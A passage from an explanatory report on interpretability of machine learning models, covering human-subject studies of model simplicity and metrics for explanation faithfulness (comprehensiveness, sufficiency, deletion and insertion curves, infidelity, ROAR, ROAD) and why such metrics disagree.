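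Every question is at least as easy to answer for trees and linear models as for neural networks, which matches the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable. Neither of the two is easier overall, because the second question is easier for linear models and the fourth is easier for trees. A finer analysis shows that, under a standard kind of assumption, finding the smallest change is harder for certain networks with 36 layers than for those with 6.

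Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, show that the difficulty of selecting a sufficient set of features also depends on whether the set is for a single input or for the model as a whole. Selecting one for the whole model is harder for linear models but easier for trees and neural networks.

Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one. They tested it against common opinion about which models are interpretable, and that opinion may be wrong. The definition also doesn't account for a particular model's size. A tree with a million leaves belongs to the same class as a tree with 16. For a model with six yes-or-no features, a computer can answer any of these questions by trying all 64 possible inputs.

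Their results are more useful for deciding which explanations software can guarantee. Suppose a bank wants to tell every rejected applicant the smallest change that would get them a loan. It can guarantee this efficiently with a tree or a linear model, at least if the features are yes-or-no, but perhaps not with a large neural network. This doesn't show whether the applicant could follow the model.

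### Testing the measures on people

Slack and colleagues tested operation counts on 1,000 people recruited online, and analysed responses from the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each person saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, all trained on artificial data with two to five features. Participants ran each model by hand on one input. Then they saw a slightly changed input, along with their earlier calculations, and had to give the new output. Guessing would have been right half the time on each task.

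On the first task, participants were right 77% of the time with trees, 64% with logistic regression and 60% with neural networks. On the second, they scored 77%, 62% and 54%, and the neural network score was not significantly better than guessing. Only 36% got both answers right for the neural network, compared with 64% for the tree.

People took longer as the number of operations rose, and a few spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. The counts for logistic regression and neural networks covered narrower ranges and didn't overlap, so the study can't separate the effect of more operations from that of a different kind of model. Participants followed the tree as a flow chart but had to do decimal arithmetic for the other two, which may explain much of the gap between trees and the other models.

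For trees, the operation count is three times the path length, plus two. The study's clearest result is therefore evidence for path length as a measure.

Lage and colleagues tested rule sets they had written themselves, which let them vary one kind of complexity at a time. They asked people to predict a system's recommendation, check a recommendation, or say whether a change in the input would make a correct recommendation wrong or a wrong one correct. The recommendations were meals or medicines for aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't appear distracted.

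They found that each additional line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, each additional term in a rule's output added about two seconds, and each new concept added about six. An example of a new concept, from an earlier paper on the same kind of task, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), is a line that defines "windy" as an alien checking the news or coughing. The results for concepts were statistically significant for both meals and medicines. The results for lines and terms were significant for only one of these, medicines according to the paper's table but meals according to its text.

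Participants had to use every concept to reach the answer, but they could skip most of the added lines. Part of the sixfold difference may therefore arise because added concepts increased the work per input, while added lines mostly increased total size. The result doesn't necessarily mean that a concept is six times as demanding as a line.

Two results count against common ways of simplifying rules. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the researchers gave a repeated condition its own name than when they left it written out, even though naming it makes each rule shorter. Repeating input conditions in more rules had no significant effect on response time, although earlier researchers had used repetition as a measure of interpretability.

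None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy first, so harder rules slowed people down instead of causing mistakes. Someone with only ten seconds to read the rules might well make mistakes.

In a separate 2018 project, Lage and others also tried including people in the training process. According to Slack and colleagues, Lage's team optimised decision trees with the help of user studies, and the proxy the process favoured, such as the number of nodes or the average path length, varied between datasets.

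### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a simpler model helps people make better decisions. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and all eight features of each. For ordinary apartments, the two-feature and eight-feature models predicted the same rounded prices, so any difference in behaviour on those apartments came from how the researchers presented the model.

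In the first experiment, 1,250 people took part. One group had no model. The others guessed what their model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. People who saw all eight weights did worst, even worse than those who saw no weights. Sparsity therefore helped with forward simulation when people could see the model's weights.

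Better simulation did not lead to better use of the model. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to follow it closely. People who saw the two-feature model's weights followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see that weight had the information to spot the mistake, but they corrected the prediction less than people who saw a black box. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

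The later experiments suggest why. In the third, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. People had probably been paying so much attention to the weights that they overlooked the odd apartment. A designer could fix this by adding a line of text, which would not change the number of features, the operation count or any other score in this section.

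### Which measures have human support

These experiments support a few measures for specific tasks, all with lay participants:

| Measure | What it tracked | What it did not track |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features in a linear model with visible weights (two or eight) | How well people predicted the model's output | How closely they followed good predictions, or whether they caught a large mistake |
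| Operations per input | Time to run the model by hand, and accuracy for trees | Accuracy for logistic regression and neural networks |
| Lines and output terms in a rule set | Time to answer, though less consistently than new concepts | Accuracy |
| New concepts in a rule set | Time to answer | Accuracy |
| Repeated conditions in a rule set | No significant effect on time | Accuracy |

Of Molnar and colleagues' three scores, the table includes only the number of features, because these experiments did not cover interaction strength or main-effect complexity. The table omits Barceló and colleagues' complexity classes for the same reason.

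Participants in all three studies also saw one case at a time. The results are therefore some evidence that the hospital should choose the tree over the linear model if a doctor needs to work out the prediction for one patient. An auditor who has to read the whole model might do better with the linear model's seven parameters than with the tree's 15 tests, but no participant had to read a model that way.

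## How can faithfulness be turned into a number?

An explanation can be simple and still misdescribe the model, so researchers also measure its faithfulness. With most faithfulness metrics, they change the input based on the explanation, run the model again, and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies it should.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives an example in which a model assigns a probability of 0.91 to the comment "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" being positive. Suppose an explanation marks "best" as the basis of this prediction. We can test the explanation without asking anyone to judge whether "best" is a sensible reason. If the explanation is right, deleting "best" should lower the probability a lot, while deleting "year's" should barely change it.

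### Removing or keeping a rationale

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, define two metrics for rationales. Write s(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full input x, and R for the rationale. Then:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because removing it should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. It should also have low sufficiency, because the model should reach nearly the same answer from the rationale alone. "Sufficiency gap" is a clearer name for this second score, since a low number means that the rationale is sufficient. Comprehensiveness can be negative, which means that the model became more confident without the rationale.

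A rationale that contains the whole input has a sufficiency gap of 0, so comparisons only make sense between rationales of similar length. To score a feature attribution, DeYoung and colleagues turn it into a rationale by taking the highest-scoring words. They repeat the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results, and they score random rankings for reference. On movie reviews, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.058 for random words.

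### A worked example

Suppose a model computes

s = 0.8 × max(x1, x2) + 0.1 × x3

and the input is (1, 1, 1), so the output is 0.9. Removing a feature means setting it to 0.

| Rationale | Output from rationale alone | Sufficiency gap (low is good) | Output without rationale | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x1} | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {x3} | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| {x1, x2} | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

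{x1} scores better than {x3} on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness, because x1 and x2 are redundant. Either of them is enough to produce the 0.8, so the model does well with x1 alone, but removing x1 changes nothing as long as x2 is still there. x3 contributes little, but no other feature can replace it.

We can check this by removing the redundancy. If the model used 0.8 × x1 and ignored x2, then {x1} would have a sufficiency gap of 0.1 and a comprehensiveness of 0.8, and it would score better than {x3} on both metrics. The two metrics also rank rationales in the same order for any model that just adds up separate contributions, because comprehensiveness is then the rationale's share of the total and the sufficiency gap is the rest.

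Real inputs are full of redundancy. A reviewer may praise a film in five sentences, and deleting one may not change the model's answer. The rationale {x1, x2} does well on both metrics, but a researcher who limits rationales to one feature can't choose it.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, score heatmaps by removing pixels gradually. To compute the deletion score, a program does the following:

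1. It ranks the pixels from most to least important according to the heatmap.
2. It sets the next batch of pixels to a constant value and records the probability of the predicted class.
3. It repeats this until the image is blank.
4. It plots the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and measures the area under the curve.

A small area is good because removing the right pixels should make the probability drop early. For the insertion score, the program starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order. Here, a large area is good.

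On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues' heatmaps scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME. Their better scores are not very surprising, because they make the heatmaps by covering random parts of an image and recording the model's output, which is close to what the two metrics do.

The three-feature model shows what the curves add. Swapping x1 and x2 makes no difference, so there are only three orders to compare (joining the points with straight lines and starting insertion from all zeros):

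| Order of importance | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

Comprehensiveness gave x1 no credit because it measured the output after only one removal. The deletion curve continues past that point, and in the first row the output collapses once x2 is also removed. The second row has the best insertion score but the worst deletion score. Restoring x2 after x1 adds nothing, so the insertion score is better when x3 is restored next. That order worsens the deletion score because the output stays high until x2 is removed.

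*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a similar split on photographs, where sharper heatmaps do better on deletion and more spread-out ones do better on insertion. A method can therefore score better than others on one test partly because of how blurry its heatmaps are.

### Infidelity

All the metrics so far use only the order of the features. An attribution that gives "best" a value of 0.8 and one that gives it 0.08 get the same score if they rank the words alike. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test the values themselves:

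infidelity = average over I of [ I · φ − (s(x) − s(x − I)) ]²

Here φ is the attribution and I is a change, drawn at random from a chosen set, that the researcher subtracts from the input. The product I · φ multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and adds up the results, which gives the drop in output that the attribution predicts. The rest of the bracket is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better, and 0 means every prediction was exact.

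The score depends heavily on which changes the researcher chooses. In the three-feature model, removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 0, 0 and 0.1. The attribution (0, 0, 0.1) predicts these drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0, even though it assigns 0 to the two features that produce most of the output. The attribution (0.4, 0.4, 0.1), which looks more sensible, has an infidelity of 0.107. If the researcher instead removes all three features at once, the output drops by 0.9, and the infidelity is 0.64 for the first attribution and 0 for the second.

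Yeh and colleagues show that several established attribution methods are each optimal for some choice of changes to the input. In one test, they removed square patches from images of handwritten digits. Their own method, designed to minimise infidelity for such patches, had an infidelity of 0.46, compared with 1.20 for SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others. SHAP did best when they switched to the changes it is optimal for. They prefer patches for images because the pixels around a single missing pixel reveal most of what it contained. That reason is specific to images and may not help someone with a table of loan applications.

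### When removal makes the input strange

All these metrics assume that the output changes because the model has lost information. But models learn from whole sentences and intact photographs. A photograph with a tenth of its pixels blacked out is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason instead.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, so lost information can explain only a small part of the original fall.

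The value that replaces a removed pixel also affects the score. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if an oval region is restored onto a plain background, the classifier may label it a balloon. They use blurring for insertion because it avoids sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

This problem affects some metrics more than others. *Making Sense of Dependence* favours deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image and insertion starts from an artificial one. By the same reasoning, sufficiency should be less reliable than comprehensiveness for short rationales, since five isolated words look less like a normal review than a review with five words missing. In the *ERASER* results on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's average sufficiency gap was −0.154,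 so the model was on average more confident with a few selected words than with the whole passage. The rest of the passage may have contained evidence against the answer, or the model may behave oddly when given fragments, and the score can't distinguish between the two.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues respond to this problem with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute a heatmap for every image in the training and test sets, and replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour. They then train a new model from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new model was trained on images altered in the same way, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels contained useful information. A large fall therefore counts in favour of the heatmap method.

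Three widely used heatmap methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels under ROAR, although all three had seemed to work when the model was not retrained. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy heatmaps, did far better than random.

ROAR is expensive. The researchers made 540 altered datasets and trained five models on each, which comes to 2,700 training runs.

A more basic problem is that the heatmap explains the original model, not the retrained one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. That is reasonable for photographs, but it is a weaker argument when accuracy does not fall. In Rudin's re-arrest example, a correct explanation would name age and criminal history, but a model retrained without them could recover some of the lost accuracy by using race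 as a substitute. ROAR would then underrate the explanation. *GANMEX* (2020), which uses ROAR to compare heatmaps, describes it as better at showing whether a method finds a dataset's key features than at testing a particular model.

The difference also affects an experiment that Hooker and colleagues offer in support of retraining. They made artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative, and ranked the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the informative ones. But all 16 features shared a source of noise much stronger than the signal, and the original model probably used the 12 "uninformative" features to cancel it. If so, the model relied on those features, and the early fall in accuracy correctly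 reflected that.

Redundancy also remains a problem. In the three-feature example, a model retrained without x1 would use x2, and x1 would again get no credit. Hooker and colleagues deal with this by removing several different fractions of the pixels, up to 90%, and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once the last copy of some information is gone.

### Filling the gaps more carefully

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw in ROAR. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, so ROAR removes pixels on the left in some images and on the right in others. The retrained model can then get the answer from where the pixels are missing. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good heatmap a bad score.

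They describe this leak with mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let C be the correct class, M the shape of the removed region, and x′ the altered image. Then:

information in x′ about C = (information in x′ about C, given M) + (information in M about C) − (information in M about C, given x′)

The researcher wants to measure the first term on the right. The second is the leak, and the third can cancel it. If the program fills the hole with a value that appears nowhere else in the image, anyone who has x′ can reconstruct M exactly. M then adds no information to x′, so the third term is zero and doesn't cancel the leak.

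Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes missing pixels harder to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise. They report that rankings then depend much less on whether the most or the least important pixels are removed first. They also found that they could skip retraining without significantly changing the results, which reduces computation by up to 99% and means that the metric tests the original model again.

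ROAD's drawback is that it removes information less completely. A pixel rebuilt from its neighbours still contains some of its original information, especially if the neighbours are intact. A method that marks scattered pixels may therefore score lower than one that marks a solid block, even if its pixels matter just as much to the model.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found evidence of such a bias in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They altered finished heatmaps with operations that used neither the model nor the data, so the changes couldn't add information about the model, but they often improved the heatmaps' ROAR scores. They attribute this to a bias toward blurry masks, and saw the same pattern in ROAD. This makes the earlier ROAR results harder to interpret. Hooker's team noticed that the top-scoring methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, seemed to remove whole objects, while the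 weaker methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image. Part of the top methods' lead may therefore come from the shape of their masks.

### Preparing for removal in advance

A developer can avoid some of these problems by training the model on partly erased inputs from the start. Erased inputs then resemble the model's training data, and a researcher can test the same model that people will use. This only works if the developer plans for it before training, and it may change the model's accuracy or which features it relies on.

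In some text models, one network selects a few snippets from a document and another makes the prediction from those snippets alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard such rationales as faithful by construction and don't compute faithfulness scores for them. But the first network receives the whole document, and its choice of snippets can reveal the answer to the second. In that case, the snippets would not be the real reason for the prediction, even though the second network received nothing else.

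Some settings have a natural replacement value. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for telling applicants why they were refused credit. The procedure replaces parts of the application with the values of a reference applicant whom the bank would approve. This is easier to interpret than a grey square, because it shows what the score would have been with, say, the approved applicant's credit history. But it can still produce strange inputs, such as a 22-year-old with a 30-year credit history, who is unlike anyone in the training data.

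### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it reasonable. Researchers often measure plausibility by asking people to mark the evidence in a text and checking whether the explanation picks out the same words. This doesn't measure faithfulness, because the people who marked the text were explaining their own judgement, and the model may have reached the same answer in another way. Plausibility and faithfulness are easy to confuse because both can be scored on an existing dataset without new human subjects.

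DeYoung and colleagues measured both plausibility and faithfulness for several methods, including LIME and one based on attention (the weights a model gives to words when it combines them). Attention matched the human markings better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had better comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all seven. These two faithfulness metrics may favour LIME because, like them, it works by deleting words and measuring how the output changes. Still, the results show that the more plausible method isn't always the more faithful one.

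The gap was widest on a set of articles about clinical trials. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human markings, attention scored 0.506 and a random ranking scored 0.014. But removing the words with the most attention had almost no effect on the model, with a comprehensiveness of −0.002 compared with −0.001 for random words. A reader would have seen sensible evidence highlighted and had little reason to suspect that the model was not using it. (The model was also poor at the task, and faithfulness scores tend to differ little from random for weak models.)

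Madsen and colleagues expect some conflict between making explanations easy to understand and making them reflect the model accurately. Explanations in ordinary sentences are usually easier to understand than highlighted words, but they may be less accurate.

Scoring an explanation by its plausibility can also penalise it for being faithful. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly from the road beneath it. If a heatmap is scored against a box that people drew around the car, it loses marks for correctly highlighting the road. A developer who chose the heatmap method that best matched the boxes could pick one that hides the model's reliance on the road, and would have no warning that the model might miss a car parked on grass.

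## Why do faithfulness metrics contradict one another?

In the three-feature example, the rationale {x1} beat {x3} on sufficiency and lost to it on comprehensiveness, although researchers use both metrics to measure faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues formally define this conflict as rank non-equivalence, which this report calls rank reversal. Two metrics are subject to rank reversal if, for some model and some input, they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. A developer comparing two explanation methods with such metrics may be able to make either method rank higher by choosing the metric.

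One small model is enough to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all conflict with one another in this way. It has four on/off features, and its output is 20 when all four are on. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Shanklin and colleagues score three attributions, using the two highest-ranked features as the rationale:

| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency gap (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
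|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one metric. The first matches the four single-feature drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0. But it has the worst sufficiency gap, because features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1. The third has the best comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2, which produce that same output of 1. The model is not unusual, since its output never falls when a feature is switched on.

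The proof shows that reversals can happen. It takes experiments to find out how often metrics disagree about real models.

### How much metrics disagree in practice

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed tests that psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results. They trained one classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and made heatmaps for all 10,000 test images with four methods. They added an edge detector as a control, since it has no access to the classifier. They then scored the heatmaps in three ways:

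- **Most relevant first.** This is a version of the deletion score that stops after replacing 100 pixels and averages the drop in the classifier's confidence. A large drop is good.
- **Least relevant first.** The program does the same from the bottom of the ranking. A small drop is good.
- **Single-pixel correlation.** The program replaces one pixel at a time and correlates each drop with that pixel's attribution. A high correlation is good.

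The first two tests ranked the methods in opposite orders. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector got the best score. Tomsett and colleagues attribute this partly to the colour that replaced the removed pixels. An edge detector ranks flat patches of colour lowest, and painting a flat patch with the average colour removes little information. Two of the real methods also give negative values to pixels that count against the predicted class, and the program removed those pixels first. This should raise the classifier's confidence, but on 59% of the images its confidence was already above 0.99, so it could barely rise. On the 1,600 images where it was 0.8 or lower, both methods beat a random ranking.

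The researchers also checked whether each metric ranked the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means the rankings are no more consistent than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. Flaws in the metrics may not fully explain these low values, since one method could really be more faithful on some images and another on others. In either case, a method's average score is a poor guide to whether its heatmap of a particular image is the best available.

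Tomsett and colleagues tested only one classifier, so they describe their results as an illustration of what can go wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, cites the study as showing that the method ranked highest by one metric is "often" ranked lowest by another, but results from one classifier can't show that this happens often. The checklist sensibly advises using several metrics and reporting where they disagree.

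*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for attribution methods, covers nine image models and five text models. It uses five metrics: infidelity, the most-relevant-first test, the gap between the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first curves, similarity to the average explanation across several models, and success at finding a patch that the researchers had planted in the image. Of the three methods compared on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, GradCAM ranked first on three metrics and last on the other two.

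Which of the three methods scored best depended on the metric, but all three beat random heatmaps on every metric that could score both.

Li and colleagues calculated correlations between pairs of metrics across all combinations of model and method. The correlations range from −0.17 to 0.59 if we reverse infidelity so that high is good for every metric. They partly reflect differences between models, so they don't show how often two metrics would rank explanations of the same model differently.

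More recent comparisons also find that metrics conflict. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) tested 17 methods with 20 metrics, in 7,560 combinations of method, metric, model and data, and reports a high risk that conflicting metrics make rankings unreliable. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail faithfulness metrics to explanations that language models wrote in ordinary sentences. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the two metrics gave different results for 36% to 54% of the explanations, depending on the model. The average was 48%, close to the 50% expected if both metrics were coin flips.

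Part of that disagreement may arise because one metric is more lenient. In an average run, the lenient metric passed the explanation in 104 of the 150 disagreements, and a stricter pass mark could remove some of these. Leniency can't explain the other 46, in which only the stricter metric passed the explanation.

### When the explanations themselves disagree

Explanation methods also disagree with one another, but that is a separate problem. Two methods can give different reasons for the same prediction even when every metric ranks the same one as more faithful.

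Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of them, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They objected when the methods gave different top features, ranked them in a different order, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. Differences in the numbers alone didn't bother them, since different methods use different scales.

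The researchers turned these complaints into measures. The simplest is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = number of shared features among the top k ÷ k

If two explanations of a loan refusal each list five features and share three, their feature agreement is 0.6. A stricter measure counts a shared feature only if it is in the same position in both lists. One study compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on the stricter measure.

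Agreement between methods also depended heavily on whether they ranked image regions or individual pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs when both ranked large regions. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which rank individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they didn't know how to choose. The researchers conclude that practitioners need principled metrics for choosing between such explanations. In a later survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of the 34 researchers and practitioners said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge. Metrics that contradict each other can't tell either group which explanation is better,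 unless someone can explain the contradiction.

### Three diagnoses

Shanklin and colleagues take three possible explanations from research on measurement in the social sciences.

The metrics may all measure the same property, each with some error. If so, researchers should look for the sources of error, and averaging several metrics may help.

Alternatively, the metrics may rest on different concepts of faithfulness. One person may call an explanation faithful only if the model's internal computation uses the features it marks, while another may accept it if removing those features lowers the model's output. Better measurement wouldn't settle this dispute, because they disagree about what counts as evidence.

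Shanklin and colleagues favour a third diagnosis, that faithfulness is a single requirement nobody has fully specified. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but people can use the same explanation to make different claims. Someone who highlights five words in a review may mean that the model needed those words for its prediction, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those words alone were enough, which sufficiency tests.

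To support this diagnosis, they split each metric into three parts:

faithfulness score = aggregation of [assessment of each comparison]

A comparison pairs the original input with an altered one. The assessment rule determines which change in the model's output counts in the explanation's favour, and the aggregation rule combines the assessments into one number. Eight metrics have been rebuilt in this form, and each rebuilt version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

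| Metric | Altered input | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes | The attribution predicts the change in output | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Sets with larger total attributions cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | Output falls | Single comparison |
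| Area over the perturbation curve | Top features replaced step by step | Output falls | Average |
| Prediction gap on important features | Noise added to top features | Output changes in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | Output stays high | Single comparison |
| Insertion | Top features restored step by step | Output is high | Average |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise added to the other features | Output stays the same | Average |

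The scheme makes it easier to see where two metrics differ. Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve (Tomsett's most-relevant-first test) both give higher scores for larger falls in output, and differ mainly in how many features they remove. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency give high scores for different results, so using the same number of features for both would not make them agree.

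### Does the third diagnosis hold up?

Shanklin and colleagues reject the rival-concepts diagnosis because all eight metrics score an explanation by the same standard, the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. But their scheme admits only metrics that work this way. It excludes metrics that measure the model's internal computation, which someone would use if they thought faithfulness depended on that computation. It also excludes ROAR, which retrains the model, and the paper covers only feature attributions and rationales. The shared standard is therefore partly a result of which metrics they selected, and researchers who prefer other metrics may or may not hold a rival concept.

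They reject measurement error as the explanation because the rebuilt metrics match the originals exactly. They conclude that the metrics must differ in the quantity they define. This is also too quick, because metrics that define different quantities can still be imperfect measures of the same thing. A mercury thermometer measures the length of a column of liquid and an electronic one measures electrical resistance. We could write an exact formula for each quantity, but both are still imperfect measures of temperature.

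Their better argument is that nobody can check whether an explanation is accurate without knowing what it is supposed to describe. In the three-feature model, for instance, sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree about x1 even though both scores are correct, so more data or a better replacement value would not make them agree.

Tomsett's data give a rough idea of how much each diagnosis explains. Using random colours instead of the average colour in the most-relevant-first test changes a technical detail, but presumably not what anyone means by the heatmap. The two versions correlated across images at 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the heatmap method, so even this detail introduced a fair amount of disagreement. Replacing the test with the single-pixel correlation changes the claim as well, from the order of the pixels to the size of their effects. Its correlation with the original test was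 only 0.00 to 0.34, and for every heatmap method it was lower than the correlation between the two colour versions.

This suggests that measurement error and differences in the claim both matter, and that differences in the claim matter more. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because the researchers estimated the single-pixel score from just 100 random pixels per image, and noise in that estimate would also lower the correlation.

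How to handle conflicting scores depends on why they conflict. Li and colleagues standardise their five metrics and average them, arguing that imperfect correlations show that the metrics capture different aspects of faithfulness. Imperfect correlations could equally come from noise, in which case averaging is a good idea. But if the metrics test different claims, a method can have a high average while failing on the claim its user cares about. Shanklin and colleagues would have the user decide which claim matters and justify the choice, as they try to do for credit denials.

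### No explanation is accurate everywhere

Two theoretical results also show why the claim has to come first. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all do the same kind of thing. Each finds the simple model g, usually a linear one, that best matches the opaque model f on a set of inputs around the case to be explained:

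g* = the g in G with the smallest average loss over the neighbourhood

Here G is the class of simple models the method can choose from, and the loss measures how far g is from f. The methods differ in their loss and in their neighbourhood, meaning which altered inputs they use and how often. For instance, LIME switches off random groups of features, while SmoothGrad adds a little random noise to every feature.

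Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns the distance between f and G:

d(f, G) = the smallest worst-case loss that any g in G can achieve over all inputs

However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst loss in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G). Because the explanation is a member of G, its loss must reach d(f, G) on some input, and the worst loss in any neighbourhood containing that input is at least as large.

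For example, suppose f(x) = |x| for x between −1 and 1, and the loss is absolute error. The line g(x) = x matches f exactly around x = 0.5, but at x = −1 it predicts −1 when the true output is 1, an error of 2. The best single line for the whole range is the constant 0.5. Its largest error is 0.5, so d(f, G) is 0.5.

The theorem rules nothing out if f is in G, because the distance is then 0 and one explanation can be right everywhere. The bad neighbourhood may also be one that nobody cares about. Once someone has chosen the neighbourhood and the loss, there is a best explanation, the one that minimises the loss there.

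The theorem is about explanations, but it helps explain why metrics disagree, because each metric also tests explanations on a particular set of altered inputs. If a researcher fits an explanation by switching features off and then scores it by adding slight noise, the test falls outside the neighbourhood the explanation was built for. The same explanation might score well on a metric that uses inputs much closer to that neighbourhood.

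### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods with two properties that many researchers consider desirable. An attribution method is complete if its numbers always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline, such as the training data or a blank image:

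φ1 + φ2 + … + φp = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

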